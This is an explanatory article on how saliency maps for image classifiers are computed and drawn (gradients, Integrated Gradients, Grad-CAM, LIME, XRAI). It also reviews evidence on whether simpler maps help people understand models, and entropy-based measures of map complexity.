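# How complexity and visual clarity affect people's understanding of saliency maps for image models

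## How saliency maps are computed and drawn

A saliency map is a picture that shows a score for each part of an image, based on how much that part influences a model's output. Researchers make these maps mostly to study image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixels of a photograph and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "lighthouse". The class with the highest score becomes the label. These networks perform far too many calculations for anyone to find the reason for a label by inspecting the calculations directly. A saliency map gives a partial explanation by showing which parts of the photograph were influential, but it doesn't show how the network used them.

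An attribution method is the algorithm that computes the scores, and different methods can produce very different maps for the same photograph and label. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) shows this with a photograph of a lighthouse and the class "lighthouse", marking the most relevant 5 percent of the image according to several methods. One of them, Integrated Gradients, scores each pixel separately to produce a pixel-level map. Scores can change from one pixel to the next, so the marked 5 percent tends to look like scattered dots or broken edges. Another, XRAI, scores whole patches to produce a region-based map, in which the marked 5 percent tends to form a few solid pieces.

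The region-based map looks simpler, but only experiments on people can show whether it helps them understand the classifier better, and whether they trust the classifier more or with better reason. The results of those experiments are hard to interpret without knowing why a given map looks simple. The attribution method may have computed fewer or smoother scores, or the person drawing the map may have blurred or cut off some of the scores.

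### Scores from gradients

A direct way to score a pixel is to ask how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write $S_c(I)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $I$, and approximate it near a given photograph $I_0$ by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

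The vector $w$ is the gradient. It holds one number for every pixel and colour channel, and a single backward pass through the network delivers all of them at once. A colour photograph has three channels, so Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude of the three as the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|$$

In the plain (or "vanilla") gradients method, a pixel gets a high saliency score if a small change to it would change the class score a lot.

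The resulting maps are noisy, with dots scattered across the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) investigated why by gradually changing a photograph, so slightly that the first and last versions look the same to a human, and tracking the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient fluctuated sharply even though the network classified every version correctly. They leave two explanations for the dots open. The network may really rely on scattered pixels, in which case the dots are faithful to it (faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what actually drove the output). Or the dots may come from local fluctuations in the gradient that have no bearing on the decision. Removing the dots assumes the second explanation, which nobody can confirm because there is no correct map to compare against.

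Plain gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although $x$ is the only input that could have produced the output of 1.

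Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, compares the image with a baseline that stands for the absence of any signal, usually an all-black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

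In the toy network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the input a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and they found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5 percent of the integral.

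The choice of baseline affects which pixels the map can highlight. A pixel's score is multiplied by its difference from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero even if the network relies on it. With a black baseline, the body of a black beetle on a pale background can be missing from the map.

**SmoothGrad** goes after the noise. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the photograph, compute the gradient map $M_c$, do this $n$ times and average the maps:

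$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)\big)$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best-looking results, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works with Integrated Gradients or any other gradient method. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's scores across noisy copies of the image, so an isolated dot survives if it appears in every copy, whereas blurring a finished map would mix the dot's score with those of neighbouring pixels. The evidence for SmoothGrad was visual inspection of 200 random images, in which its inventors judged its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. Coherence in this sense is a matter of alignment, the overlap between the marked area and an object in the image,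 and good alignment does not show that a map is faithful.

**Guided Backpropagation** cleans up the gradient by changing the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, altered what happens at each ReLU. Write $X_n$ for the input that the ReLU received on the way forward and $R_{n+1}$ for the signal that arrives on the way back. The true gradient lets the signal through wherever $X_n$ was positive. The guided version requires the signal to be positive as well:

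$$R_n = R_{n+1}\cdot \mathbf{1}(X_n > 0)\cdot \mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

Guided Backpropagation shuts out every neuron that would lower the activation under study. The resulting maps are very crisp and often look like a pencil drawing of the object. They no longer show a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and their crispness can mislead viewers. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. A viewer may see the dog's outline in fine detail but learn almost nothing about why the network classified the image as "boxer".

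### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

That cat-and-dog photograph comes from *Grad-CAM*, in which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted a map that does depend on the class. Their method works at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. This layer is late in the network but still retains information about location. It outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid $A^k$ records how strongly a learned pattern, such as an ear or a wheel, occurs at each position.

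The calculation has two steps. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight for the chosen class, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then it adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

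The ReLU throws away positions that speak against the class. Without it, Selvaraju and colleagues found, the maps sometimes spilled over onto other objects.

In VGG and AlexNet, the Grad-CAM grid measures 14 by 14, which gives 196 scores. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so each score covers a block of 16 by 16. To fit over the photograph, the map is usually enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with gradual transitions. The smooth edges of the blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures come from this interpolation, not from any measurement of the network.

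Selvaraju and colleagues note that the cat is easy to locate on the map, but the map's coarseness leaves it unclear why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than some other cat. To recover details such as the stripes, they multiply the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

### Scores from covering parts of the image

The remaining two families need no gradients, only the ability to run the classifier again on an altered photograph. In **occlusion**, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with the square at position $p$, the natural score is the loss in output:

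$$a(p) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

In one photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell steeply when a square hid the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball" when the ball was left in view. The size of the square limits the detail of the map, since nothing smaller has a score of its own.

**LIME** covers many patches at once, then estimates which of them mattered. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for any kind of classifier, including text classifiers. It works on a photograph as follows.

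1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the image into $d$ patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which researchers call superpixels.
2. LIME greys out a random selection of patches and runs the classifier on the result, many times over. A list $z$ of zeros and ones notes which patches were hidden (0) and which were visible (1).
3. LIME fits a linear model $g(z) = w \cdot z$ to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original photograph. The fitted weight $w_i$ becomes the score of patch $i$.

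With $f(z)$ for the classifier's output on the altered photograph, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero weights}$$

where $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows. A weight of 0.3 for the patch with the lighthouse lantern would mean that showing this patch raises the output by about 0.3, on average, among images close to the original. Every pixel in a patch then receives the patch's score, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) spells out. The setup there used 50 patches and 1,000 samples, out of $2^{50}$ possible combinations of hidden and visible patches.

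The limit $K$ deliberately keeps explanations simple. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight. In their image example, they set $K$ to 10 and showed only the patches that favoured the class, with the rest of the picture in grey.

The way an image is divided into patches greatly affects its LIME explanation. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and varied only the segmentation. They repeated each explanation with fresh random samples and measured how consistently the patches were ranked, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 with Quickshift, a superpixel algorithm for natural photographs, 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm, and 0.98 with a plain 4-by-4 grid.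 The grid surely benefited from having only 16 patches to rank; when the researchers combined text boxes with increasingly fine grids, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Patches that followed the printed text also revealed that the classifier relied on identification codes on the pages, a shortcut that superpixels often hid.

The same experiment indicates how well a linear model approximates the network. The linear model captured 22 percent of the variation in the classifier's output with SLIC and 57 percent with the best segmentation. These figures come from scanned pages and may not carry over exactly to photographs. Still, a LIME picture with a few clean patches can rest on a rough fit, and the picture doesn't show how rough the fit is.

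### XRAI: building regions out of pixel scores

XRAI combines the two approaches by using pixel scores from Integrated Gradients to rank patches. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, had noticed that scores for single pixels can be unreliable even when their sums over larger areas are reliable. They built an artificial two-pixel "image" in which both pixels matter equally at the point of interest. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero, depending on how the function behaved far from that point. The sum of the two scores was always correct, as completeness guarantees.

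XRAI first divides the image into segments. Because no single segmentation is clearly the right one, it runs the same segmentation algorithm at six scale settings, from fine to coarse, and pools the results. The segments from each setting cover the whole image, so the pooled segments overlap heavily. XRAI drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the others by 5 pixels so that they include the edges of objects.

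It then computes Integrated Gradients twice, once from a black baseline and once from a white one. A black pixel has no distance to travel from black but the full distance from white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the two distances always add up to 1:

$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1$$

Dark and bright pixels therefore get an equal chance to contribute, and the black beetle reappears.

The last stage is a loop. XRAI starts with an empty mask $M$. For every segment $s$ still in the pool it computes the attribution per pixel that the segment would add,

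$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

where $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment not yet in the mask. The segment with the highest $g_s$ joins the mask, and the loop repeats until the mask fills the image or the pool is empty. The order in which segments join is the ranking of regions.

Suppose segments A and B do not overlap. A's scores add up to 6 over 100 pixels, and B's add up to 8 over 400 pixels. B has the larger total, but XRAI picks A first because A averages 0.06 per pixel and B only 0.02. Now suppose there is also a segment C, which contains all of A and has a total of 7.5 over 150 pixels. C averages 0.05 per pixel, so XRAI still picks A first. Once A is in the mask, C would add 50 new pixels with a total of 1.5, or 0.03 per pixel, which is higher than B's average. The final order is A, C, B, so the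 region grows outwards from its densest part before XRAI adds a weaker area elsewhere.

Kapishnikov and colleagues produced their published results with a variant that they mention in a footnote. It divides the total attribution of the enlarged mask by the mask's area. After A, adding C would give 7.5/150, or 0.05, and adding B would give 14/500, or 0.028, so C still comes before B. But a segment that adds 10 pixels with no attribution would give 6/110, or 0.055, and would be added before C. The formula with $s \setminus M$ avoids this problem, and they say it can produce better results.

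To draw a map from XRAI's ranking, the user chooses how much of the image area to show. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the top 3 percent covers one bird and the top 10 percent covers both. When XRAI's regions match whole objects, it is because segment boundaries follow edges in the photograph and the scores happen to concentrate inside them. The algorithm does not favour segments that people would find meaningful.

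Summing scores over a region removes detail, which can make a map clearer or hide useful information. In the map explaining "cat" for the cat-and-dog photograph, both animals have pixels with positive scores and pixels with negative scores. The cat's total is positive and the dog's is negative, so summing turns a confusing map into a correct one. Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to explain a diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from a retinal scan. The rims of the lesions scored positive and their interiors negative, so they concluded that the network was using the boundary of each lesion. Summing over a segment that contained a whole lesion would hide this difference.

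To test XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred a photograph completely, sharpened it again in the order given by the map, and measured how quickly the classifier recovered its answer. On a scale where higher is better, XRAI scored 0.72 on the Inception network, Grad-CAM 0.70, and Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines 0.60. XRAI evidently kept the information the classifier needed even though it groups pixels into regions. However, they tracked progress by the image's compressed size rather than the area sharpened, partly because counting area penalises methods that produce connected regions. They did not test the maps with human viewers, and they cite earlier work for the idea that people find regions easier than pixels.

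### From scores to a picture

Every saliency method outputs a grid of numerical scores. Drawing them requires a series of further choices, which together make up the display. These choices matter, although people tend to treat them as technicalities. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that the viewer sees only the drawing, and that a naive drawing may not reflect the scores faithfully.

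The first choice is whether to keep the sign of each score. Taking **absolute values** makes positive and negative scores look alike. With plain gradients this often does little harm, because the sign only shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the output. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient even though the ball is the object the classifier detects. They found absolute values clearer on ordinary photographs, but they advise keeping the sign for handwritten digits, where it carried useful information because the digits are always white on black. With Integrated Gradients, a negative score means that the pixel lowered the output, so taking absolute values makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

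**Clipping** caps extreme scores before the map is drawn. A few pixels often have scores far above the rest, and if the colour scale includes them, everything else looks dark. Smilkov and colleagues lower all scores above the 99th percentile to the value at that percentile. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives about 500 pixels the same brightest colour, so the map no longer shows the differences among them.

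After clipping, most displays **rescale** the scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes information about their absolute size. The brightest spot on the map will have a score of 1 whether the classifier gave the output a high probability or one barely above the next most likely output.

**Smoothing** a finished map averages neighbouring pixels, which removes speckle but also obscures the exact location of anything small. An enlarged Grad-CAM grid looks similar, but it had no fine detail before it was enlarged.

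**Thresholding** shows everything above a chosen value and hides the rest, so all gradation is lost. The rule for choosing that value also matters. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15 percent of the maximum to draw boxes around objects, while Müller's lighthouse pictures keep the top 5 percent of the area. A cut-off relative to the maximum marks a smaller area when the scores are concentrated than when they are spread out, so viewers can tell these cases apart. A fixed-area rule like Müller's always marks 5 percent, even if the scores are nearly uniform and no part of the image stands out.

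Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, put clipping, thresholding and colour into one formula. A rescaled score $t$ maps to a position on the colour scale:

$$c(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le p_0 \\ (t - p_0)/(p_1 - p_0) & p_0 < t \le p_1 \\ 1 & t > p_1 \end{cases}$$

With $p_0$ at 0 and $p_1$ at 1, the viewer sees the full range of scores. Moving the two points towards each other raises the contrast but hides differences among the lowest and highest scores. When the points meet, the heatmap becomes a mask with only two values. Zhao and colleagues used this to compare masks, contour lines and heatmaps of the same scores.

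A made-up row of five pixels, scored by Integrated Gradients, shows how much can vanish along the way:

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Absolute value | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Clip at 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Rescale to 0–1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

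Pixels 1, 4 and 5 end up identical, even though pixel 1 counted against the class, pixel 4 counted mildly in favour, and pixel 5 outweighed all the others together. Leaving out the clipping would not fix the map, because pixel 4 would then rescale to 0.06 and only pixel 5 would be visible.

Saliency maps have no standard **colour** scheme. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison figure for the cat and dog image, red marks strong evidence for the class in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them. This is because an occlusion map in the style of Zeiler and Fergus plots the probability that remains after part of the image is covered, which is lowest where the covered part was important. A reader who misses the caption will therefore read the occlusion map backwards. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive scores green and negative ones red on the retinal scan,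 so the map shows the sign of each score. Zhao and colleagues used a scale from dark through red to bright yellow, so viewers can rank the scores by brightness alone.

The last step is to show the scores together with the photograph. One common **overlay** places a semi-transparent heatmap on top, which lets the viewer relate the two but hides some of the photograph and tints the rest. Another multiplies the photograph by the scores, so that important parts stay visible and the others fade to black. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) describes this as a soft window over the image. The result looks sharp and easy to read, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of that sharpness comes from the photograph. A crisp edge in the original can appear in the overlay even if the scores have no edge there, and black pixels stay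 black however high they score.

### Simplicity from the method and simplicity from the drawing

Müller's lighthouse figure varies the display and the scores separately. It shows the same Grad-CAM scores as a heatmap and as the top 5 percent of the area. It also uses the top 5 percent display to compare scores from Grad-CAM, XRAI and Integrated Gradients.

Many published comparisons change both the method and the look of the map. Suppose that people predict a classifier's behaviour better with a Grad-CAM heatmap than with a speckled gradient map. The heatmap may have helped because its smooth blob was easier to take in, because Grad-CAM depends on the class (Guided Backpropagation, for example, hardly does), or because the red-to-blue colour scale was familiar. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) also notes that different methods work at different layers of the network,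 which skews any comparison between them. An experiment can show that simplicity itself helps only if it redraws the same scores, or finds another way to vary map complexity (the amount of detail in a map, which researchers estimate by entropy or sparseness) without changing the method.

Redrawing the scores with a lower threshold or a wider colour range can recover detail that a drawing hides, but not detail that the method never computed. A Grad-CAM map, for example, cannot show that the network responded to the rim of a small lesion and not to its centre. XRAI falls between these two cases because it computes pixel scores in full and then replaces them with a ranking of regions. It counts as a method here because the viewer receives different scores, but the underlying pixel scores can still be checked.

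### What studies measure

Studies of how people use these maps measure task performance, self-reported understanding and trust. Many use a model-prediction task, in which people predict the model's output, or its accuracy, on images. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, treat success at this task as a sign of understanding, on the grounds that someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do. In other studies, people label the images themselves with the model's help. Questionnaires often measure self-reported understanding as part of "explanation satisfaction", which covers how well people feel they understand the system and how content they are with the explanation. Kares and colleagues define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that it will do something important,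 whether or not one can monitor it. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to use it. More trust can lead to overreliance, in which people agree with the model when it is wrong. An increase in one measure also doesn't guarantee an increase in the others. Müller notes that saliency maps often raised people's reported trust in a model without improving the work that people and model did together.

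## Why a simpler picture might be understood better, or worse

Every saliency map leaves something out. People who favour simple maps think that sorting through extra detail hurts viewers' understanding more than missing it does, and critics think the opposite. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from psychology and from experiments with written explanations, so it applies to images only by analogy.

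### Memory, search and effort

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) draws on George Miller's 1956 estimate that working memory holds about seven items. But an item can be large. The string CIAFBINSA is nine items to someone who reads it letter by letter, but three to someone who sees CIA, FBI and NSA. By the same reasoning, a bird-shaped patch is one item, while several hundred dots on a bird are too many to remember. The limit matters less while the map stays on the screen than when viewers have to compare several maps and apply what they learned to a new image.

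Dense displays may also slow down visual search. Lage and colleagues cite a 1980 theory by Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade that people spot an item at once if it differs from everything around it in one feature, such as colour. If only a combination of features sets the item apart, they have to check the candidates one by one. A red patch on a grey photograph stands out by colour alone, but searching a speckled map is closer to checking one by one, because the viewer is looking for dots that are both bright and on something meaningful.

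Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, argue that visual explanations should be simple, quick to read and coherent, meaning that they fit what the viewer already believes and what the image shows. They reason that people save mental effort and settle for an understanding that seems good enough, so many viewers will stop too early and misread an explanation that needs careful analysis. They therefore want designers to make the correct reading easy. They don't think simplicity alone is enough, because a Grad-CAM heatmap is simple but its blobs have no recognisable shape. Instead, they propose sketches made of a few meaningful lines. They acknowledge that the advantage may shrink when people have time to think, and that they did not test whether sketches help anyone catch a model's errors.

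### The preference for a single cause

People also seem to like simple explanations for their own sake. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two other diseases could each cause one. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease.

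That is a sensible choice if all three diseases are equally rare. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{single disease}) = \frac{50}{750} \approx 0.07, \qquad P(\text{both others}) = \frac{610}{750}\times\frac{620}{750} \approx 0.67$$

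The pair of diseases was ten times as likely, yet over a third of the students who saw this version chose the single disease. Across all versions, students behaved as if the one-cause explanation started out about four times as likely as the two-cause explanation.

In a third experiment, students saw test results for individual aliens instead of totals, and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19 percent on average. The others estimated 8 percent, and the true figure was about 7. Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation had probably inflated the first group's estimates. When she spelled out how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17 percent of students chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent at the same odds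 without that information.

These results suggest that viewers will readily accept a map with one highlighted patch, but not that they will be right to do so. The preference for simple explanations also has limits. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people want few *unexplained* causes, rather than few causes overall. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced one effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure. A classifier's label is one effect that often has several causes in the image, so the joint-cause case is probably the closest match.

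Other experiments found that people tended to prefer more complex explanations. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people preferred to explain an effect by a set of causes that were together enough to produce it, rather than by a single factor that was not. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, argue that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains.

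### Shorter rules and faster answers

Lage and colleagues measured how well people could use explanations of different lengths, rather than only which ones they preferred. Each explanation was a list of written rules about a fictional alien's food preferences or medical treatment. One example, from the technical report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a given recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right.

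The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. Two of the experiments varied length, with 2, 5 or 10 rules and either 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from 2 rules to 10 added roughly 8 to 9 seconds. The evidence was stronger in the medical version (p < 0.0001) than in the food version (p = 0.003), although the paper's text describes the effect as significant only for food. People also rated longer rule lists as harder to use, but length had no significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study by the same group, also found that people took more time with longer explanations and liked them less, with little effect on accuracy.

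New concepts slowed people down more than length did. Some rule lists relied on intermediate concepts, each a combination of facts about the alien, and every additional concept added about 6 seconds to response times. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination was written out inside the rule than when it had its own name and definition, the opposite of what Lage and colleagues had expected. Packing details into one unit may therefore help only if the unit is already familiar. In a saliency map, a patch shaped like a bird is familiar, unlike an irregular superpixel that covers half a wing and some sky.

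The flat accuracy is weak evidence that length is harmless. Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so most of the difficulty would appear as slower answers rather than errors. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, and only 367 of the 900 participants remained in the analysis. More importantly for saliency maps, the rules fully described the imaginary system. A shorter list described a simpler system and left nothing out, so the experiments tested the effect of reading more detail but could not test whether omitting detail misleads people.

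Research on other written explanations is divided. Lage and colleagues cite one study in which people found longer models harder to simulate, and others in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, a position paper by Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), questions the common assumption that simpler rule-based models are more interpretable. Detail can also affect trust. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations raised trust but led to overreliance, while short ones prevented overreliance but lowered trust.

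### What a tidy picture can get wrong

Critics of simple maps point out that the model itself may rely on messy patterns. Smilkov and colleagues could not rule out that the scattered dots in gradient maps mark pixels the network really uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label very well but can be disrupted by pixel changes too small for people to notice. These patterns alone are enough to train a good classifier. The paper argues that as long as a model relies on them, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

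If that is right, redrawing the map only hides the problem, and the remedy is to train a different model. The paper calls for building human assumptions into training. As a small example of training's effect, Smilkov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images made the resulting maps cleaner. Those maps may look simpler because the classifier has changed, so their simplicity need not be a distortion.

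A second objection is that a mask doesn't show the strength of the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed people who were judging skin lesions, one complained that a plain outline "always has the same intensity". Their own sketches do show strength, but with only two levels of darkness, because three or more were less legible in pilot tests.

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, raise a problem that affects both simple and complex maps. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a map highlights a dog's ears, the model may be responding to their pointed tips or to the width of their base, and a viewer who doesn't know which cannot predict how it will label another dog. This matters most when the classes look alike. Colin and colleagues suspect this problem is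 why none of the maps they tested helped people predict how a classifier would tell kit foxes from red foxes.

Colin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between completeness and understandability. At one extreme, an explanation could list all the model's parameters, which would be entirely faithful and enough to predict the output for any image, but no one could understand it. At the other extreme, it could offer a simple rule that anyone can understand but that is wrong about how the model works. They expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere in between. They also warn that agreeing with the evidence in an explanation doesn't mean a viewer has learned how the model works. This complicates the demand that explanations be coherent, since viewers have little reason to question a picture that fits their beliefs.

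If some of the detail in a saliency map is noise, removing it makes the map easier to read without making it less faithful. Even the most detailed pixel-level map is far from complete anyway, because it covers a single image and contains far less information than the model's parameters.

### One simplification that helps and one that misleads

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfinch". A pixel-level map puts 90 percent of the total score on the bird, in hundreds of separate dots, and scatters the rest thinly over the leaves. A region-based map highlights the bird as one patch. A viewer of either map can work out that hiding the bird would probably change the label and hiding the leaves would not. This is obvious from the patch, but a viewer of the dots has to notice that they are densest inside the bird's outline. The patch doesn't show whether the beak mattered more than the wing,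 but the viewer doesn't need that detail to predict the effect of hiding the bird or the leaves.

Now take a classifier that separates wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a real one on biased photographs, and it relied on the background. In this invented version, both the animal and the snow count:

$$S_{\text{wolf}} = 0.05 + 0.40\,a + 0.35\,s$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the animal is a wolf and 0 if it is a husky, and $s$ is 1 if there is snow and 0 if there is grass. The classifier labels the image "wolf" when the output is above 0.5. For a wolf on snow, the output is 0.80, and the snow accounts for 47 percent of the increase from the starting value of 0.05.

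Suppose the wolf covers 20 percent of the photograph and the snow covers 60 percent. The wolf then scores 0.020 for each percent of the area, and the snow only about 0.006. A display of the highest-scoring 20 percent shows the wolf and nothing else. The scores are correct and the picture is clear, but nearly half the evidence has disappeared because it was spread over a large area. A viewer who concludes that only the animal matters will make these predictions:

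| New photograph | Output for "wolf" | Classifier's label | Viewer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 0.80 | wolf | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | 0.45 | husky | **wolf** |
| Husky on snow | 0.40 | husky | husky |
| Husky on grass | 0.05 | husky | husky |

The viewer is wrong only about the wolf on grass. A full heatmap with a faint tint over the snow would give the viewer a reason to doubt in that case, though it wouldn't show whether the animal was enough without the snow. The same 20 percent display would work well for a classifier that relied mainly on the background. If the snow contributed 0.70 and the wolf 0.05, the snow would have the higher score per unit of area, and the display would show only snow.

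### What each side predicts

Researchers could test the case for simplicity by redrawing one model's scores with different amounts of detail and asking people to predict the model's output on new images. If the advocates of simplicity are right, people will read the simpler maps faster and, when time is short, predict more accurately with them. The difference in accuracy should shrink as people get more time, as it may have in the rule experiments.

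The critics predict that simple maps will lead to more errors wherever the display has dropped something the model used. The experiment can detect this only if it includes images like the wolf on grass, because the misled viewer in the example would get a perfect score if every wolf were on snow and every husky on grass. Colin and colleagues' trade-off implies that both sides are partly right, and that accuracy should first rise and then fall as detail is removed. Their objection about "where" and "what" implies that the amount of detail should make little difference for classes that look alike, such as two species of fox, because no version of the map shows which feature mattered.

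## Measuring how complex a saliency map is

To test whether simpler maps are easier to understand, researchers need to measure how simple each map is. Some measures capture how concentrated the raw scores are, while others capture how much detail the finished picture contains. These measures can rank the same maps in opposite orders, and few have much support from studies of human perception.

### How concentrated the scores are

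Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed measuring complexity by Shannon entropy. They first convert the score $a_i$ of each pixel into a share of the total, then compute the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

Lower entropy means a simpler map. The entropy $H$ ranges from 0, when only one pixel has a nonzero score, to $\ln n$, when all $n$ pixels have equal scores. If $k$ pixels have equal scores and the rest have zero, the entropy is $\ln k$, so $e^H$ is a rough count of the pixels the map marks. Entropy doesn't depend on the sign of the scores.

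Bhatt and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that people cannot process a lot of information at once. They acknowledge that a map with evenly spread scores may be faithful even though it is complex. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same measure for explanations of text and gives the same reason. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes the measure as convenient to compute but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity.

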